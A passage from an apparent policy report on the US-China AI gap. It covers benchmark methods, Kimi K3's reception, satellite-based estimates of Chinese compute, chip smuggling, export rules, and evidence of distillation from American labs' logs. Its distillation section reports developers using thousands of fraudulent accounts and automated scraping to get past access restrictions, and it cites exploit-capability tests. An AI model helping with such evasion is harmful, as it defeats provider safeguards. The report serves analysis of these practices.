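The April figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The June figure is Bloomberg Intelligence's, reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The October figures and Stanford's 2.7% come from *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. Tom's Hardware described Mozilla's report in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The last row comes from *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, in which Ahmed (2026) warned of trouble from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

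Some publishers have an interest in the result. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy. Zhang runs an AI institute at a leading Chinese university. But differences in units and methods explain more of the spread in estimates than these interests do. Most estimates that measure the gap in months and use a broad mix of tests fall between four and eight months.

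### How one gap can be both 3 percent and nine months

In Arena's November ratings, the best Chinese model was 34–46 points, or 2–3%, behind the leader, which had 1,527. But Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released on 5 February, was still in seventh place with 1,503 points, ahead of every Chinese model. By that measure, Chinese developers had not yet matched a model that an American company had released nine and a half months earlier.

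Another problem with the percentage is that the zero point of Arena's scale is arbitrary, as on CAISI's. If Arena had set all its ratings 1,000 points lower, a 40-point lead would be about 8% instead of under 3%, with the same votes. Stanford used Arena ratings for this comparison in its 2025 edition. If it did so again in 2026, its 2.7% corresponds to a lead of about 40 points, which means the leading model would win about 56% of votes. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* contrasted the 2.7% with a gap of over 30 percentage points in May 2023. That improvement is real and large, but Stanford's description of the gap as "effectively closed" is too strong for a lead that older American models also hold.

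Bloomberg Intelligence's percentages make more sense if they come from ordinary test scores, but then they depend on how hard the tests are. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave each model 63 attempts on a test of programming with the Rails software framework. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 92% and Kimi K3 in 90%, a difference of one attempt. On the tax test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 17.1%, Kimi K3 13.4% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro 6.9%. In relative terms, Kimi K3 scored about 2% below Claude Fable 5.1 on the first test and more than 20% below GPT-6 Sol on the second. Surge AI sells data and tests to AI developers, so it benefits when its test looks hard, but the pattern doesn't depend on its figures alone.

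Artificial Analysis changed its index between April and July, and the gap between two unchanged models roughly doubled. In April, Kimi K2.6 scored 54, six points behind GPT-5.5. In July it scored 44, while GPT-5.5 was close to Kimi K3's 57. An April score for one Chinese model and an August score for another may therefore come from different versions of the index.

Votes and tests can also disagree about which model is better. On Arena, ERNIE 5.0 ranks above GPT-5.2, which is in 108th place even at its high reasoning setting. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 scores 153.8, higher than Qwen3.7-Max. OpenAI's models led that index in August, but none was in Arena's top 15 in November. Many everyday questions are easy enough for both models in a comparison, so voters choose by style and ratings bunch together. On CAISI's scale, where a point means the same as on Arena's, V4-Pro was 460 points behind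 GPT-5.5. In November, an updated V4-Pro was only 69 points behind Arena's leader, close enough to win about 40% of the votes against it.

Scores on public tasks probably overstate Chinese models' ability in some cases. scaling01 points out that the abilities in Artificial Analysis's index are visible and easy to train for, and that Chinese developers have gained on American ones faster there since the autumn of 2025, despite having less compute. Training for a test can raise a model's score by more than its general ability, though it isn't cheating if the model hasn't seen the answers, and some of what the model learns is useful elsewhere. ECI uses a wider range of tests, which is one likely reason Kimi K3's lag was 5.3 months on ECI and 1.5 months on Artificial Analysis's index.

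The size of the gap depends on the date of the comparison because progress comes in jumps. In September, Arena gave Claude Fable 5 the highest text rating, 1,506, and GLM-5.3-Flash had 1,475. By November, GLM-5.3-Flash had gained one point, but Google had released the Gemini 4 models, and the gap to the leader had grown from 31 points to 51. Bloomberg Intelligence published its 3% figure after the September release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but before most of those Gemini models came out.

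Converting points to months takes care, even within one index. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models in early 2026 at four months, or eight points, and compared eight points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, though OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart. Mozilla's estimate uses data from the research organisation METR on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. scaling01 estimates that this length doubles about every four months in software engineering. At that rate, a model 4.4 months behind the leader can handle tasks slightly less than half as long.

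### Kimi K3 and the vanishing lead

Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026. Within hours it ranked first in Arena's front-end coding ranking, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In the text ranking it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and beat the standard version of Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). The article warned that the model had been available for only hours and that early results might overstate its reliability.

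Other coverage was less careful. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened by declaring the American lead "gone" and suggested that the eight-month lead CAISI found when it tested DeepSeek might have collapsed. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, belongs to Alibaba, which had also just presented a new model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, told Chow, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on."

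The idea that the gap was "weeks" came from release dates. Kimi K3 appeared seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Fable 5. The gap would have been a few weeks if Kimi K3 had matched both models in general, but Moonshot AI's own figures didn't show that. By scaling01's count, the company published results on 35 benchmarks, and Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. Most of the benchmarks were agent or vision tests, and none covered cyber, biology or chemistry.

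Artificial Analysis published its results the next day and ranked Kimi K3 third in its index. The model also came second on AA-Briefcase, a private test of long office tasks, so its success can't all come from training on public questions. Kimi K3 cost $0.94 per task in the index, compared with $2.75 for Fable 5 and $0.32 for GLM-5.2. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a few days later that Kimi K3 took about 2.5 times as long as Fable 5 on each AA-Briefcase task. On a test of factual knowledge, Kimi K3 gave more correct answers than Kimi K2.6, but its hallucination rate, a measure of how often a model makes up an answer instead of abstaining, rose from 39% to 51%.

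Kimi K3 did less well in early results from Epoch AI, scoring below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Using these and other scores, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5, close to American models from February. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3 its capabilities and related discontents* that this was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert was more impressed. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, he thought the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from an earlier, debated estimate of six to nine.

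A week after the release, the British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at cyberattacks. This was a different ability from the one Arena's voters had judged, and a model can be the best at designing web pages while being months behind at breaking into networks. The finding therefore did not refute the headlines, though some readers thought it did.

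Later rankings supported the modest view. Arena added Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5, to its text ranking on 27 July and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. By November, Kimi K3 and Opus 4.8 were both outside the top 15, while the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were in it. Kimi K3's win over Opus 4.8 was therefore weaker evidence than it had seemed, because Arena's voters also preferred some of Anthropic's earlier models to Opus 4.8. Kimi K3 did better on Artificial Analysis's index, where Mozilla's September data still showed the best open-weight model only two points behind Fable 5.

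### Models that companies keep to themselves

Rankings cover almost only released models, and American companies sometimes wait months before releasing one. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview. The company gave it to selected organisations on 7 April and released the similarly capable Fable 5 to the public on 9 June.

Mythos Preview's effect on an estimate of the gap depends on whether the estimate looks backward or forward. Most estimates, including CAISI's, measure how long ago American models reached the level of current Chinese ones. Mythos Preview doesn't change these estimates for Kimi K3, which was at the level of older, weaker models. A forward-looking estimate predicts how long China will need to reach the current American level. Projecting from the trend, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level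 around 7 March 2027. That is nine months after Fable 5's public release, 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release and more than 12 months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview.

scaling01 also suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models in July because of legal uncertainty about dangerous capabilities. If so, part of China's apparent progress was American caution. This is hard to test, but the releases of the following two months fit the idea.

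Chinese companies may have better unreleased models too. Startups such as Moonshot AI need users and investors, so they have good reason to release a strong model quickly. ByteDance and Alibaba have other income and could afford to keep one for their own products, but public rankings can't show whether they do.

Even for released models, the score may not match the performance a customer gets, because many companies host the same open-weight model and some run it less accurately than others. Artificial Analysis launched a separate index in August 2026 to measure this loss of accuracy.

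### One race or several

Gul argues that Chinese companies could each lead in a different field, so people may be wrong to wait for one of them to beat OpenAI or Anthropic at everything. ByteDance has tried to lead in video with its generator Seedance, which alarmed Hollywood studios in 2026. China would also stay near the frontier if one or two of its developers failed.

*Two Loops* (2026), a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a similar difference between national strategies. American labs have concentrated their money on frontier models, while China, short of advanced chips, has favoured open models and rapid use throughout the economy. Chan told Congress that Beijing's "AI Plus" programme is meant to bring AI into factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. A factory that needs a cheap model to inspect parts gains little from one that excels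 at mathematics, so a six-month lag may make almost no difference to it.

Model rankings don't measure how widely the models are used, but usage figures give some indication. China Daily reported that in the 30 days to 7 October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash processed about 85 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, more than any other model, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash came third with about 55 trillion. OpenRouter doesn't record use inside Chinese companies' own apps or by people who download the weights, and a large number of tokens doesn't necessarily mean a large economic benefit.

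People who worry about security can reply, with good reason, that some abilities matter as soon as one model has them. Anthropic tested models on 100 tasks that involved taking control of a program through a flaw in it. In the results quoted by Willison (2026), Claude Mythos Preview took full control in 6% of trials and GLM-5.3 in 4%, while Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never did. The step from 0% to 4% is tiny as a change in average score, but for someone defending a network it is the difference between an attack that a model can't carry out and one that it sometimes can. Anthropic may be biased because it competes with Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, though the result also shows a rival close behind Anthropic's own model.

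scaling01 makes a broader version of the argument. If models keep improving at programming, the first country with superhuman programmers would gain a large strategic advantage, and the number of copies it could run would matter as well as their quality. On that view, even a lead of a few months could be decisive, provided the leader had enough chips to use it.

The spread of cheap models still matters, even given the security argument. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Mythos Preview, and its weights are free to download. In the newsletter *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, emphasised UK AISI's warning that defenders have only a short time to prepare before frontier cyber abilities become available without the same safeguards. The lag in months is roughly how long a cyber agency has to fix its systems. Figures on price and adoption are more useful to a trade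 ministry, which could reasonably worry about Chinese competition even if the lag were a year.

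## Chips, data centres and satellite images

Analysts can test and rank a model only once it is finished, but they can count hardware earlier because a developer needs chips to train the model, and later more chips to answer customers' questions. The chips need a building, a power supply and cooling equipment, all of which are visible in satellite images. Only a few factories can make advanced chips, so analysts can also trace them from the factory to the buyer.

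Construction also gives some warning. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that the AI buildings on Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, took about two years on average to go from the first work on the shell to nearly full operation.

### From a photograph to a number of chips

Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI ranking, also keeps a public database of AI data centres. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

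Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that usually starts with a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. If that gives only a city or a county, the researchers look through free, blurry satellite images for freshly cleared land, then buy sharper images of the most likely sites. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by its combination of cooling units with fans on the roof or beside the walls, a row of diesel generators, and an electrical substation. In China, a plain rectangular building often covers the substation, but the cables still come out of the building.

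Nearly all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the cooling equipment gives away the power. The researchers count the cooling units, measure the fans and estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a formula they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can use. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. The next step turns watts into chips:

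Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and network)

For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI sets the second overhead at 1.74, so a chip that draws 500 watts takes up 870 watts of the building's IT power. Finally, Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each and gives the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. An H100, which dates from 2022, can in theory do 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations per second.

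For a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI used the method to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts from seven cooling towers with two fans each, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. In other cases its estimates were between 77% and 118% of a reference value. These checks somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted it using the same reference data. It expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

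### Horinger, step by step

Epoch AI applied the method to Huawei in November 2026. The table combines figures from Epoch AI's directory with those in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

| Step | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the AI buildings | Four finished buildings with dense cooling | Some AI buildings have little visible cooling |
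| Measure the cooling | 286 megawatts of IT power | The formula's error |
| Leave out what isn't in use | Three buildings running, 76% of racks occupied: 170 megawatts | The 76% is for the whole district, not for Huawei's buildings |
| Infer the chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B | Nobody outside has seen the chips |
| Multiply by speed | 81,000 H100-equivalents | The speed comes from Huawei's disclosures |
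| Add an error range | 36,000 to 141,000 (90% confidence) | |

Several clues suggested that three of the buildings were running. One picture showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when something moves while the satellite records one colour after another. Cars were parked outside one of the buildings.

The researchers inferred the type of chip in each building from the models Huawei was selling four months before the building opened, because they assumed that Huawei installs chips about four months after selling them. The 170 megawatts work out at about 1,500 watts per chip, including its share of the servers and network. According to Huawei's figures, a 910C is equivalent to 0.76 of an H100, so 105,000 of them equal about 80,000 H100s, and the older 910Bs add a little.

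As a check, Cottier and Bye compared the result with Huawei's total sales. They estimate that Horinger holds about 11% of the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of the largest sites in the country. The check isn't fully independent, because they also used the sales data to infer the type of chip.

### What 7 percent means

The largest AI data centre in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has about 7% of its computing capacity, though the error range for Horinger alone means the share could be anywhere from 3% to 12%.

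The comparison covers only one site in each country, and Horinger may not be China's largest. Cottier and Bye thought two other Chinese sites probably matched or slightly exceeded it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts one of them at 123,000 H100-equivalents, which is one and a half times Horinger's total and about 11% of Colossus 2's.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. Horinger's 14-fold gap is 3.8 doublings, which puts it about 27 months behind the record. Most broad estimates put Chinese models only four to eight months behind American ones, so the size of a country's largest data centre is evidently a poor guide to the quality of its models.

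One reason is that companies need most of their compute for things other than pre-training, such as failed experiments, later stages of training and serving customers. DeepSeek's figures imply that V4-Pro's pre-training took 9.7 trillion trillion operations, which Horinger could do in three and a half days if its chips ran at a fifth of their theoretical speed. A shortage of compute therefore limits how many ideas a company can try and how many users it can serve well before it becomes severe enough to stop the company from training one good model. Distillation can also save some compute.

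The H100-equivalent measures only theoretical speed. Chinese chips run on software that Epoch AI has called bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, so developers may get less out of 81,000 H100-equivalents of Ascend chips than out of 81,000 actual H100s. In that case, the 7% figure understates the real gap.

### How many chips Huawei makes

An estimate for the whole country has to start from chip production. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes most of them. Engineers can learn a lot about a chip by buying one and taking it apart. In 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found a processor made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020.

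CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the specifications of the 910B with those of the original 910 from 2019. It attributed only 75% of the theoretical performance gain to better hardware. It also found that Huawei had reduced the number of active cores, the units that do the calculations, probably because too many chips were faulty or SMIC had too little capacity.

Forecasts of Huawei's supply of Ascend chips in 2025 differed by a factor of four. Jeffrey Kessler, the US Under Secretary of Commerce responsible for export controls, told a congressional hearing in June 2025 that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). *Huawei to produce no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025* (2025) reports his figure as a ceiling. Independent analysts at SemiAnalysis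 counted 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the 910C.

The figures may differ partly because Kessler was talking about what Huawei could make and SemiAnalysis about what it shipped. A company can ship chips built around processors made earlier, possibly abroad. Epoch AI's estimates are much closer to SemiAnalysis's. Epoch estimates that total sales of the 910C had reached 907,000 by the end of March 2026, which would be hard to reach if Huawei had made only 200,000 Ascends of all kinds in 2025. Shipments are also the better measure of how much compute Chinese developers have. A low figure suited Kessler's department because it makes the export controls look effective, although he warned legislators at the same hearing against a false sense of security.

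The estimates agree more closely on China's share. Testifying before the Senate Banking Committee in June, Feith (2026) cited a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026. That is 1–2% of the 6.89 million forecast for the United States. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total at about 4% of Nvidia's. The first percentage is lower partly because the US total includes chips that Nvidia doesn't make.

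Huawei's immediate bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2028, and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. Huawei would therefore produce about 1% of Nvidia's total compute. Even if it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%. Such forecasts depend on how fast Chinese memory factories improve, which is much harder to judge than the number of cooling towers at a data centre.

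### Smuggled chips

Production figures leave out foreign chips that enter China illegally. Court records are the firmest evidence of this smuggling, because prosecutors must prove their allegations or persuade the defendant to admit them. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Such cases give only a minimum for the total smuggled, because they exclude smugglers who weren't caught.

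The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, drew on reporting by the New York Times to describe how it grew:

- In late 2023 the US Department of Commerce extended its ban on AI chip sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever in the world they operate.
- Three weeks later, a newly founded Singaporean company took over Megaspeed. After four more days, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.
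- It had no customers and no experience of running data centres, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.
- Alibaba then signed up as its main customer, and Megaspeed used billions of dollars in financing to buy AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because it was Singaporean on paper.
- In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list, but other companies kept supplying it with Nvidia's chips.

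Most of these clues are about ownership, dates and money, and an official could have noticed them without satellite images. They support the suspicion that Megaspeed was a front for Chinese buyers, but they don't show how many of its chips went to China and how many stayed in data centres elsewhere in Asia, where Chinese customers could use them over the internet.

Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the affair in the first week of December 2026. According to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), he admitted after 11 hours that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but maintained that Nvidia hadn't known. Because Nvidia had every reason to deny it, the admission is good evidence that chips reached China, but it doesn't show how many. McGuire considered the number of diverted chips the most important question of the hearings, and wrote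 that Huang could not or would not answer it.

Black-market prices are an indirect measure of how many chips reach China. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. Either fewer chips were getting through or more people wanted them, and an analyst can't tell which from the price alone.

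Nvidia also plans to verify where some chips are, starting with cloud companies outside the United States. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reported that Nvidia had given no start date. According to CSET, such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China, but it would not reveal that a company in Beijing was using a chip in Malaysia.

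### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

A company can get access to chips without smuggling them by renting them abroad. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that the chips were in a Norwegian data centre run by the British company Nscale. The customer on paper was a Singaporean subsidiary called Spring, which accounted for 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. Nscale's filings for its planned US share listing didn't mention ByteDance directly, and a supporting document named Spring only as a significant customer.

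A satellite image of the Norwegian site would have shown the building, and perhaps its power, but not the tenant. Even inside China, Epoch AI can say only that the chips at the large VNET site are "possibly" ByteDance's. An accurate estimate of the compute in China can still miss what Chinese developers use abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argued that the US government needed some scheme for cloud companies to identify their customers, because it could not otherwise know how China was using the compute.

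### The export rules in November 2026

On 19 November 2026 the United States began to control chip rentals as well as sales. In announcing the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes.

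| Transaction | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China | A licence, if the supplier knows about this use |
| Supplying advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, except for qualifying companies with American headquarters or an American parent |
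| Continuing to provide significant compute to Chinese companies under older arrangements | A licence within 90 days |

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 comes to 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast, so around 300 would reach it. ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway would total more than six times the threshold. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's chips between connected sites, because the rule adds up the compute of data centres that work as a unit.

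The rule depends on what the supplier knows, and a supplier may not recognise a subsidiary with an unfamiliar name. Still, licence applications should give the US government new records of rented compute. The legal position of existing rentals is less clear, and Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about them contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

The same rule formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration had already stopped enforcing. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to sell certain chips directly to China. Among other conditions listed in the Federal Register, a supplier may ship no more than half as many units of a product to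 China and Macau as it ships to US customers, and the buyer must screen remote users. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200 chips would give China an amount of computing power that it could not produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

McGuire pointed out another gap, which let suppliers sell AI chips without a licence to Chinese companies inside the United States. One such company was Aivres, an affiliate of the blacklisted server maker Inspur and possibly one of Megaspeed's sources. He expected Congress to pass further measures by the end of the year, including one to bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

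Nvidia had tightened its own terms before the rule appeared. Downing reported that its overseas cloud partners faced a quota of 51% non-Chinese business.

### What developers say about their chips

Chinese developers are much more willing to discuss Huawei's chips than Nvidia's. In early December 2026, DeepSeek published the software it uses to run models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Engineers with access to these chips can test the software, so it is better evidence than a press release, but it doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek has.

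In September, TechNode (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre it was building in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI treats this chip as about half an H100 in its forecast for Horinger, so the planned chips would equal nearly 80,000 H100s, about as much as Horinger has now. This was still a plan, and it depended on how many chips Huawei could produce.

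DeepSeek intended to use the Huawei chips to answer users' questions and had no plans to train on them. Training is harder on unreliable hardware because thousands of chips have to work in step for weeks, whereas answering a chatbot question takes only a few chips a few seconds. DeepSeek may still prefer other chips for training, so a model that runs on Huawei chips was not necessarily trained on them, though headlines often confuse the two.

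Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim, along with leaked remarks by DeepSeek's founder about Huawei's systems. Meituan's chips would be fast enough. Even if each were half as fast as an H100 and ran at a fifth of its theoretical speed, 50,000 of them could repeat V4-Pro's pre-training in about 11 days. Outsiders would need Meituan's training logs to know whether the chips and their software ran reliably for that long.

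### Could China hide a large training site?

A site the size of Colossus 2 would be difficult to hide. Epoch AI argues that chillers reveal large data centres, because billions of dollars' worth of equipment has to be kept cool. But some designs, such as Amazon's standard data centres, have no obvious fans outside and can still house tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects these designs to become less practical as chips pack more power into the same space.

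In December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute, with a range of 30% to 79%, even though most owners weren't trying to hide their sites. Part of the rest is in places the researchers haven't yet examined, and the many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of compute. A government with its own satellites and more staff should find more. There are also longer lists, such as the 207 data centres in China listed in 2025 by the intelligence company Strider and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank. Analysts can use such a list to decide where to look, but the number of sites is a poor measure of compute. For example, Horinger's north zone has nearly the same buildings as the other zones but so little cooling that Epoch AI left it out.

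A single training run is far easier to hide than a giant site. Repeating V4-Pro's pre-training over three months would take about 3,200 H100s running at a fifth of their theoretical speed. Even at Horinger's rate of roughly 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, they would draw less than 7 megawatts, 4% of what Horinger uses. The chips could be housed in a building that looks like an ordinary data centre, or on one floor of a large one. Experiments and later training would add to this, but a project several times larger would still be small next to the sites in Epoch AI's database.

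When Epoch AI launched the database, it projected that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100s' worth of compute, more than twice what Colossus 2 has now. A developer could try to spread such a run over many smaller sites. According to *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026), American companies are already starting to link data centres in different regions because limits on power and cooling make it hard to fit more than 100,000 chips in one place. As this becomes more common, site-by-site counts will be less informative, since the photographs don't show which buildings are working together. But a secret run on the scale Epoch AI projected would need far more chips than Huawei makes in a year, and investigators might notice the missing chips before anyone found the buildings.

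## Distillation: evidence from American companies' records

Chinese developers can train their own models out of public view, but Claude, GPT and Gemini are closed, so developers can only query them through servers run by other companies. Each request leaves a record of the account, the time and the text. These records are the main public evidence that Chinese developers distil American models, and they sometimes show what a developer is about to release.

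### What a usage record can show

A developer that wants training data for a coding model will ask a stronger model for code in bulk. It can train its own model to imitate the answers. It can also ask the stronger model to write practice tasks, or to grade answers from the developer's model for use in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that strengthens behaviour that earns high scores. Each use produces a different kind of request, so someone who reads the logs can guess which skill the developer is working on and how far it has got.

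A single request seldom looks suspicious, so companies look for large volumes of similar requests that concentrate on a few valuable skills and come from accounts that behave alike. Working out who is behind the accounts is harder, because the logs don't record who the account holders work for.

Some innocent activity looks similar to distillation. Chinese developers test American models to fill the comparison tables in their technical reports. One common benchmark, MMLU-Pro, has about 12,000 questions, so running it a dozen times would produce nearly 150,000 exchanges, each a request and its answer. Chinese programmers also use American models for everyday work. The content of the requests usually shows whether they were made for distillation, but American companies have published very little of that content.

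### From OpenAI's memo to the White House

OpenAI began raising distillation privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. On 12 February 2026 it sent a memo to the House select committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American work to train its next model, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and written code to collect outputs automatically, as quoted in The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

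*China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026) quoted more of the memo to the same committee in April. Mahmood directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. In the quoted passages, OpenAI reported signs of distillation by several other large Chinese developers and some university laboratories, as well as attacks from Russia. Some attackers used its models to filter data and replace human graders, as well as to copy answers. The passages don't give the number of accounts or requests.

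Google published its own findings on the same day as OpenAI's memo. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed to be an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google blamed distillation on researchers and private companies around the world but didn't name any company or country. Mahmood nevertheless cited this document as evidence that Google had accused Chinese companies, whereas the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) noted that Google had not identified who was responsible.

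Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, is the most detailed account so far. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three developers.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
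| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, understanding images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

DeepSeek had Claude produce harmless alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thought this was probably meant to teach DeepSeek's own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. If so, this is one way the censorship that government testers measure gets into a model.

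Anthropic also noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could therefore see from its logs which skills MiniMax was working on when outsiders could not yet test the model. When Anthropic released a new model of its own, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours.

MiniMax made almost 90 times as many exchanges as DeepSeek, but it didn't necessarily learn 90 times as much. An agent that writes software may need dozens of exchanges for one job, while a single exchange can produce a full worked solution to a mathematics problem.

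Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot AI's to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with MiniMax's published product plans. Outsiders can't check these attributions without the logs, and Anthropic argued in the same announcement that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. But it also admitted that thousands of fraudulent accounts had got past its checks, even though it doesn't sell Claude in China.

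The White House took up the accusation on 23 April, when the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memorandum that the government had "information indicating" industrial-scale distillation by foreign entities based mainly in China (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*). The memorandum named no company (Defense One, 2026). On X, Kratsios wrote of "tens of thousands" of disguised connections. The next day, the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Anthropic had named the same three developers, which suggests that the government was relying at least partly on American companies' findings.

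### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September three American agencies named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies were the FBI, the cyber defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications.

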